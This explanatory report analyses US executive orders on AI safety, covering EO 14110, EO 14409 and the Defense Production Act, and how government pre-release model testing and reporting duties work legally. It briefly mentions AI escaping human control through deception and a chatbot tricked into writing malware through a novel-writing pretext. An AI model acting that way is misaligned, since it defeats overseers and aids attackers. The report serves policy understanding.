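# Executive orders on AI safety: what they oblige developers to do, and how government review before release works

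## Background: executive orders, frontier models and the agencies involved

Since 2023, two US presidents have used executive orders to set policy towards frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Part of that policy is to let the government examine new models before their public release. Joe Biden signed Executive Order (EO) 14110 in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, then signed EO 14409 in June 2026, after AI models had become good enough at hacking to worry officials. How much either order could require of companies depends on what an executive order is and whom it instructs.

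### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but lawyers accept the power as part of the office, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a report for Congress's research service. In one of the first, George Washington asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Many modern orders are also routine, such as those that set up an advisory committee or have agencies review how they serve the public.

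An executive order can have the force of law, but only if the president had the power to issue it. That power must come from the Constitution, which makes the president head of the executive branch and commander-in-chief, or from a statute in which Congress delegates some of its own power to the president. Harry Truman relied mainly on his position as commander-in-chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Orders on domestic matters usually need a statute. If somebody sues, judges compare the order with what Congress has allowed, using a test from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills.

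Executive orders go to officials because officials work for the president. A president can tell the Treasury Secretary to form a working group within 30 days, and can fire a secretary who refuses. Private companies don't work for the president, so the government needs a law from Congress to make them act. A House committee wrote in 1957 that executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls that description widely accepted.

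An executive order can affect companies indirectly, through a statute. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump ordered the Secretary of Agriculture to use the Defense Production Act to keep meat and poultry plants running. The Act lets the president give priority to contracts that matter for national defence. Any obligation on meat companies came from the Act and the Secretary's decisions under it. An order on AI can be read the same way, by identifying the official it instructs and checking whether a statute lets that official demand something from a company, though sometimes no statute does.

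The Administrative Procedure Act sets out how agencies must make decisions and lets courts review them, but the Supreme Court has held that the Act does not let courts directly review the president's own actions. Richards notes that a company that objects to an order will therefore normally sue the agency that carries it out and argue that the agency has exceeded its authority under the statutes.

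Presidents like executive orders because they are fast. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, a draft goes through the White House budget office and then to the Attorney General, who checks its legality, but presidents have skipped even these steps without legal consequence. Cancelling an order is just as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Trump revoked EO 14110 even faster, on his first day, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

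An order can also fail while it is still in force. In his first week as president, Obama ordered the first steps towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, but it was still open in 2024. A president cannot use an order to spend more money than Congress has provided, which matters for any order that gives agencies new technical work.

Revocation does not undo everything that officials did under the old policy, though. *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on the research service's work to report that a new president can drop a predecessor's order at once, but that the ease of changing other policies depends on the form they took. For example, Biden's Commerce Department had an AI Safety Institute, which announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. After Trump revoked EO 14110, SSTI reports, the department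 kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities. CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's aims, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

### Orders, rules, agreements and requests

News reports on AI policy tend to mix up four things officials can do. The four differ most in what happens to a company that refuses.

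| | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What a company risks by refusing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Officials; companies only through a statute | Nothing, unless a statute backs the demand | Any president can revoke it at once |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from Congress, usually after public comment | Everybody within the rule's scope | The penalties in the statute | The agency repeals it, usually by the same slow procedure, or a court or Congress overturns it |
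| Agreement | An agency and a company | The parties, as far as the terms go | Nothing for declining to sign; for a breach, whatever the terms and contract law provide | By its own terms, or when the parties renegotiate |
| Request | An official | Nobody | No legal penalty, though perhaps official displeasure | When the official drops it |

A valid agency rule creates an enforceable duty, meaning that a court or agency can impose a penalty on anyone who breaches it or compel them to comply. Agencies can also use their statutory powers on a single company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which bars a company from giving foreign persons access to a named technology without a licence. The department issued the directive under export law, not under EO 14409, which came in the same month.

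EO 14409, officially titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, binds federal officials and makes no request of any company. It tells the officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government early access. Companies later receive an invitation from the officials, and a company that accepts may then sign an agreement. On the day Trump signed the order, Cameron (2026) wrote in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asks technology companies to share new models voluntarily, which is a fair description of what the White House wanted but not of the order's text. Officials finished the framework in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House had no plans to publish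 it (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how far its terms resemble a contract.

On 29 September 2026, the White House presented a new executive order together with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order instructs the government, while the Accord is a set of promises by six companies about internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Although the companies signed the Accord, their pledges are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

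Requests are the hardest of the four to identify, since an official can make one by phone. They can also overlap with negotiation. In July 2026 the government and AI companies were discussing voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. A company can legally refuse a request, but the government making it may also buy the company's products and decide on its export licences. Informal pressure means official requests or warnings that are not legally binding but that a company may fear to refuse. The main case is the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026.

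### Why governments want to see models before release

Developers do not fully know what a new model can do until somebody tests it. A public release is hard to reverse, and it also gives criminals and foreign intelligence services access to the model. Biden's order, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. EO 14409 is much narrower, since its early-access arrangement covers only cyber capabilities.

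That focus is largely due to one model, Anthropic's Mythos. The company announced it in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for public release, according to Cameron. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the process that led to EO 14409 and its framework back to that announcement.

Early access gives officials information and defenders time to fix software flaws. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists understanding AI capabilities and international competition among the purposes of government testing. The extra time matters more for cybersecurity. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, their defenders want to use it to find and repair those flaws before attackers have the same tool. EO 14409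 therefore provides for trusted partners, organisations that get access to a covered frontier model before its general release. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Giving the government an unreleased model also carries risks, because someone there could leak or misuse it. EO 14409 therefore makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

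### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

A model vulnerability is a weakness in the AI system itself. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a computer virus but comply when the user claims to need one for a novel. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary software, such as a mistake in an email server's code that would let an outsider read everyone's mail. The same chatbot might discover this existing flaw by reading the code.

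Different people have to fix them. The chatbot's developer can deal with the novel trick by improving the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. For example, the developer can train the model to refuse or add a filter. But the developer can only report the email server's flaw to the people who maintain the server. They have to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the server has to install it, which can take far longer than the model needed to find the flaw.

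EO 14110 uses "vulnerability" in both senses. Its definition of "AI red-teaming" covers testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, while its list of dangerous abilities includes "automated vulnerability discovery", which means finding flaws in other people's computers. In EO 14409 the word mostly refers to ordinary software, and the clearinghouse that Trump told the Treasury to set up is for finding and patching "software vulnerabilities". The phrase "advanced AI vulnerability detection", in the clause on grants, could be read either way. Cameron described the clearinghouse as a way to fix "AI software vulnerabilities", which readers could easily take to mean flaws in chatbots.

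The two kinds interact. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, its own weaknesses are more dangerous, because anyone who gets past its safeguards obtains a tool for breaking into other systems. Testers therefore have to look at ability and safeguards separately. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what the models are able to do. To test whether the safeguards work, evaluators need the version customers will get.

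### The agencies

Six federal bodies matter most:

- CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency of the Department of War (formerly Defense), has a director who decides which models count as covered frontier models.
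- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools.
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity, and the other agencies have to consult this office on both the threshold and the framework.
- The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and shares responsibility for the framework with the NSA and CISA.
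- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls; EO 14409 does not mention it, and its power over companies comes from export law.

The division of labour between CAISI and the NSA is a bit awkward. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, but Trump did not name it in EO 14409 and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role on the framework. So a developer may work with CAISI for months, even though the NSA decides whether the model is covered.

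In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency.

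### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs EO 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes EO 14110.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs EO 14409.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 3 August 2026: a White House official confirms to CBS News that the voluntary framework is final.
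- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign the Accord.
- 3 December 2026: the White House announces deadlines for the Accord's commitments, the first of them on 31 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

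## Reading an order for duties: Executive Order 14409 clause by clause

To find out what an executive order requires, a reader can ask five questions about each clause. Who is the subject of "shall", the word drafters use for a command? What must that person do? What is the deadline? Which law does the president cite? What happens if nobody does it? The first question is usually the most informative, because the subject is nearly always an official rather than a developer.

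In the Federal Register, the government's official journal, EO 14409 takes up three pages and contains "shall" 13 times. In nine of those instances, the order assigns a task to an official or a government committee.

| Section | Who "shall" act | Job | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Put the cyber defence of national security systems first | 2 July 2026 |
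| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 2 July 2026 |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems and widen access to security tools | 2 July 2026 |
| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury | Form the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July 2026 |
| 2(e) | Director of the White House budget office | Find out whether existing grants could pay for work on vulnerability detection | 2 July 2026 |
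| 2(f) | Director of the federal personnel office | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August 2026 |
| 3 | Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Build a classified benchmarking process and design the voluntary framework | 1 August 2026 |
| 3(a) | Director of the NSA | Make the determination on covered frontier models | No separate date |
| 4 | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting crimes that involve AI and hacking | None |

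Trump set the deadlines at 30 or 60 days from signing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) converts them into dates. The other four uses of "shall" place no duty on developers either. Two are rules for interpreting the order, one makes the whole order subject to existing law and available funding, and one requires the Department of War to pay for publication.

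Trump cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as his authority and names no particular statute. He doesn't need one to assign work to his own officials. Section 4 does cite statutes, for the federal crimes of identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It is the only part of the order that could help put a private person in prison, but as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out, it creates no new offences. Using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, for example, was already a crime before the order.

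The "Binding Operational Directives" in section 2(c) bind civilian federal agencies, not companies. The law firm King & Spalding still advises developers to watch them, expecting them to define the new framework further. That seems like the wrong place to look, because Trump gave the framework to a different group of officials in section 3, with a later deadline.

An official who fails to do one of these jobs risks dismissal but faces no penalty under the order. The official may also have a lawful excuse, because section 5(b) makes the whole order depend on money that Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

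### What developers "would be able to" do

Section 3 places no duty on developers, though it is where one would most likely appear. It requires the three secretaries to design a framework "with AI developers". Developers' own part is optional, since the order says only that they "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help select those partners.

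The phrase "would be able to provide" makes the clause an option for developers. "Shall provide" would have looked like a command, and lawyers would have looked for a statute to support it. A developer could train a model that is better at hacking than Anthropic's Mythos and release it without telling the federal government, and this would not breach EO 14409. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, because the arrangement covers less if major developers decline to join.

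Even for officials, section 3 is incomplete. It sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, and it gives no instructions for what to do if officials examine a model and conclude that it is dangerous. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported in May that the draft postponed the second question, and the signed text does not resolve it.

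The order doesn't make entirely clear what the NSA director decides. The officials must "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, that sentence means the director sets the threshold. Arnold & Porter take it to mean that the NSA also has the final say on which models meet the threshold. This is probably how it works in practice, since few people outside the NSA could apply a classified test.

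### How far section 3(c) reaches

Under Section 3(c), probably the most quoted sentence in the order, "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. All three would make a developer wait for official permission. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reads 3(c) as a disclaimer that the drafters included because they expected critics to call the framework a back-door licensing scheme.

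Lennett writes that the text "explicitly forbids" an FDA for AI, which is too strong. The verb in 3(c) is "authorize". If section 3 does not authorise licensing, officials who want it must find the power elsewhere, and nothing in 3(c) stops them from using that power.

The words "this section" also limit the disclaimer to section 3, although *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes it as covering the whole order. The difference is small in practice, because the other sections contain nothing that resembles a licensing power, but 3(c) is not a general promise about federal policy. It also does not cover milder requirements. A rule that developers must notify the government a week before release, but need not wait for a reply, would arguably not count as licensing,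 preclearance or permitting.

Section 5(a) applies to the whole order, including 3(c). It preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so if Congress has given a department the power to require licences for something, the department still has that power. The Commerce Department's export-control directive to Anthropic relied on a power of this kind.

So 3(c) does fairly little as law. An agency could not cite section 3 to defend a licensing rule in court, but it would have struggled to defend one without a statute anyway. The clause matters more as a statement of policy, because an official who proposes licensing has to explain why the president should reverse his published position.

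### Who could go to court

Under Section 5(c), the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or ...", so it gives no one a right to have a judge enforce it. The phrase "at law or in equity" covers money and commands to do or stop doing something, which are what people usually want from a court. Most modern executive orders end with nearly the same sentence.

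If a developer gives officials a covered model and they still have not agreed on the trusted partners after 30 days, the developer cannot sue them for the delay. The order does not oblige it to keep waiting, however, so it can release the model. A leak would be more serious, but the developer could not base a lawsuit on the order's confidentiality requirements. It would need a signed agreement with the government or a statute that protects trade secrets.

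A security company that wanted early access and did not get it also has no claim under the order against the officials who left it out. A developer that submitted its own model cannot use the order to sue a competitor that skipped the process, because 5(c) also rules out claims against "any other person", which legally includes companies.

An ordinary citizen might think the NSA has set the threshold too high, if they could find out what it is. They might also object to a missed deadline, but the order gives nobody a right to sue over a delay, even one of six months. The framework was ready within two days of its due date.

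Section 5(c) concerns only rights that the order itself might have created. It does not affect any right a person has under the Constitution, a statute or a contract. A company can therefore still sue an agency that uses another law against it.

This leaves the president and Congress to make sure officials follow the order. Congress can hold hearings or attach conditions to agencies' funding. It could also write the duties into a statute. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members consider whether the federal government should require some models to be tested before release.

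### The draft that Trump did not sign

The framework was planned as voluntary well before the final text. On 8 May, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the coming order would not require developers to get government approval for their models. The White House then planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and invited technology executives, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand.

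Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the venture capitalist David Sacks spoke with Trump between the Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, and Fortune (2026) describes the last-minute lobbying as his success. He reportedly argued that companies already cooperated with the government, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory (Gizmodo, *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead.

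The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to a source who spoke to Semafor, while the opponents had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Conservatives were also divided. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the president to sign. Gizmodo also repeats Politico's explanation that the White House could not get enough chief executives to come to the ceremony.

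Trump signed on 2 June, in private. Gizmodo had published the draft in full, so anyone can compare the two texts, and they are almost identical. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable changes, both in section 3:

- **The access period.** The draft had up to 90 days and the signed order has up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR.
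- **The consultation chain.** In the draft, the three secretaries had to consult the director of NIST. In the signed order they consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" that director.

The second change is minor, since NIST belongs to that department and officials only have to consult it either way. The shorter access period matters much more to companies. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases. A source told Axios that there were also doubts about whether a company could show its model to allied governments, which run their own safety tests, during the 90 days. These reports do not identify who settled on 30 days.

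Sections 3(c) and 5(c) are identical in both versions. If Sacks's main worry was that voluntary review would become compulsory, the new text did not address it. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" and said of Sacks that "he lost the war". The law firm Linklaters was more positive and found the order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts had suggested. Cooksey's reading fits the text better, although 60 days is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. The shorter period did not change developers' duties, because the 90 days were also something they "would be able to" offer.

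### What lawyers expect to follow

Lawyers who advise developers mostly agree that the order requires nothing of their clients today, but they emphasise different things about its future. Arnold & Porter call it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. They point out that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, and think agencies could use that gap to develop incentives for joining. Voluntary standards could later become part of regulations or government contracts. King & Spalding also see the order as a significant step towards a federal framework for regulating AI.

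Levi and colleagues put more weight on the voluntary terms. They call the American approach "comparatively light-touch" next to the European Union's AI Act, which has mandatory rules and large penalties, and they find no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. But they too think the framework could become a foundation for more oversight, and they warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners.

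The politicians and policy analysts Lennett quotes are blunter. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, does not believe it is voluntary and wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

Sanders is right about the text, and Thierer may still be right about what officials do with it. No clause in EO 14409 directs officials to favour companies that take part or punish those that do not. If an agency made participation a condition of a contract, the duty would come from the contract. Close reading of the order cannot settle whether agencies will do this. Law firms write these alerts partly to attract clients (Skadden's carries a notice that some states consider it advertising), so they have a reason to find something that a company should prepare for. Their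 warnings may still be right, but "significant step" is a judgement about politics rather than law.

### The renaming order

The same five questions take less time with EO 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Its main "shall" applies to the executive branch, which must write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" on its websites and in its letters and reports. Agencies have no deadline for switching, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), but the president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of the new term. The command applies only as far as the law permits, and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Until Congress acts, the new name covers the same technology as the old one, according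 to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Companies can still say "AI". Trump has called people who avoid the new term "the enemy", but Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old one in early December.

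## Finding a statute that makes an order bind a company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because the steelworkers' union was about to strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

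Truman could have tried the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which then let the government requisition property, but the government's lawyers called the required procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, along with powers to set prices and settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The rest of the Act survived, and 70 years later Joe Biden used it to demand reports from AI developers.

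### Jackson's three categories

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson sorted a president's actions by what Congress had done about the same subject:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is "at its maximum", because he has his own powers and those Congress gave him. He loses only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
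- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
- **Congress has ruled the action out, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson thought Congress had ruled out the steel seizure because it had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. His categories are not always easy to tell apart. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), a case about frozen Iranian assets, the Supreme Court described them as points on a spectrum and treated Congress's long acceptance of a practice as a kind of consent.

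Whether an AI order binds a private company depends on whether an act of Congress lets the president make that specific demand. A statute that lets officials collect reports does not necessarily let them delay a release. EO 14409 doesn't need such a statute because it demands nothing from developers.

Suppose a president instead ordered every developer to get CAISI's approval before releasing a model. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by July 2026, so the government would probably have to argue that Congress had been silent and that the president could act alone to protect national security. That position is weak, since Truman lost with a similar argument about steel for weapons during a war.

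### The reporting duty in EO 14110

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is the only place where an AI order has demanded reports from developers. It directs the Secretary of Commerce, who "shall require" companies to report. Biden named the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the source of that power and gave the Secretary 90 days to start.

Developers of the most capable models, or companies that showed an intent to develop them, had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

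- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

NIST was supposed to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require them to run new tests or wait for an official's approval, so a company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day without breaching the section.

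The order defined the models partly by their dangerous abilities, and a developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards. Since nobody can measure abilities before a model exists, Biden also set temporary technical thresholds, which the Secretary could replace:

| What triggers a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
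| A computing cluster in one data centre | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second |

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 12 days at full theoretical speed to train a model with that many operations, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at full speed. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic data could help somebody design a pathogen.

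In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was already using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Every quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any training run over 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The proposal would also have raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

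The proposed rule never bound anybody. An agency has to publish a final version before a rule takes effect, and the bureau had not done so when Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025.

### What the Defense Production Act lets officials demand

Most of the DPA is about getting industry to make things. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to collect information.

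Section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president gather information. The president may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to require reports from "any person", inspect records and "premises or property", and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act.

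A person who wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For a company, the general federal sentencing law can raise the fine to $200,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. Executives would worry more about prison. A company that defied a judge's order to answer a subpoena would also risk contempt of court, and those fines can grow until it complies. Officials must keep most of the information confidential, and one who leaks it also faces a fine.

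An aggressive administration might try to use section 705 to obtain more than reports, by arguing that a model on a company's servers is "property" and that testing the model is an inspection. No court has ruled on that argument. Even if a court accepted it, section 705 would let officials examine the model but not stop its release.

Title I might also give agencies early access to models. An agency could place a priority order for the use of a new model, and the developer would have to serve the agency before its other customers. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision for Title I sets the same maximum as section 705, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and a developer could say it doesn't sell unreleased models, let alone ones with safeguards removed.

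### Does the information power reach safety reports?

Republicans and the industry saw Biden's use of the DPA as overreach, according to Axios. No court ruled on this before the order was revoked, so the dispute is still open.

The best argument for Biden's side is the text. Congress wrote "any person" and "in his discretion", and it defined national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. If the armed forces and power companies will depend on a few AI models, officials have reason to ask who controls those models, whether a foreign government could steal them, and whether they work reliably. Commerce has sent compulsory surveys to manufacturers for decades. In November 2026, the Departments of War and Commerce announced another, which covers about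 500 manufacturers and concerns obstacles to 3D printing for defence. Newsroom America lists it among its stories on the Act.

Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, supports a broad reading of the Act, though he is writing about renewable energy rather than AI. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

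The best argument on the other side is also about the text. Section 705 exists to help officials carry out the rest of the Act, which is about contracts and production. Biden did not order any AI models under Title I or subsidise any under Title III, so it is fair to ask what the reports were helping to administer. Developers would also have had to report every quarter for as long as they trained large models, which looks more like bank supervision than a survey of industry with an end date. Congress had not mentioned AI safety in the DPA, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has said that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

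*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", used by both parties under a growing definition of national defence. Grabow means this as a criticism, but a government lawyer could use the same history to show that Congress has watched presidents use the Act broadly and kept renewing it. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in Dames & Moore.

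Whether the statute authorizes a reporting demand probably depends on the kind of report. Questions about computing clusters and the security of model weights resemble an ordinary industrial survey, since they concern what the country can produce and whether an enemy could take it. Demands for safety test results are harder to defend, particularly under a permanent rule. A developer could ask a federal court to set the rule aside as beyond the statute, or refuse to answer and make the same argument when the government tried to enforce its demand. Suing first is safer, because refusing risks prosecution.

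### What revocation left, and whether the Act is in force

Trump cancelled the instruction to the Commerce Secretary when he revoked EO 14110. In a second order three days later, he told officials to find other actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. But a president cannot repeal a statute, and section 705 has not changed since 2023, so Trump or a later president could restore the reporting duty with a short order. Axios reported that as of July 2026 Trump had not invoked the DPA against AI developers, although he had used it several times for energy and minerals.

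Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but sometimes late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the Act lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025, and a defence law in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026.

The next extension came in a stopgap funding bill. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the bill's August text, changes the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million in DPA money for oil refineries on 8 October, after the old expiry date.

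The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026, and was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. Even if the rest of the Act expired then, officials could demand information until December 2028, because the information power in section 705 applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But they would find it harder to explain why they needed new safety reports to administer an Act that had mostly ended.

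A House committee has voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer extension, to September 2031. The bill, H.R. 7688, would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. It would not settle whether safety reports are covered. The Senate had no matching bill in August.

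### Why 10^26 operations would now miss most models

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In 2023 this seemed a reasonable way to pick out the most dangerous models before testing, since developers mostly got better models by using more computing power. The measure is also objective, and a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts.

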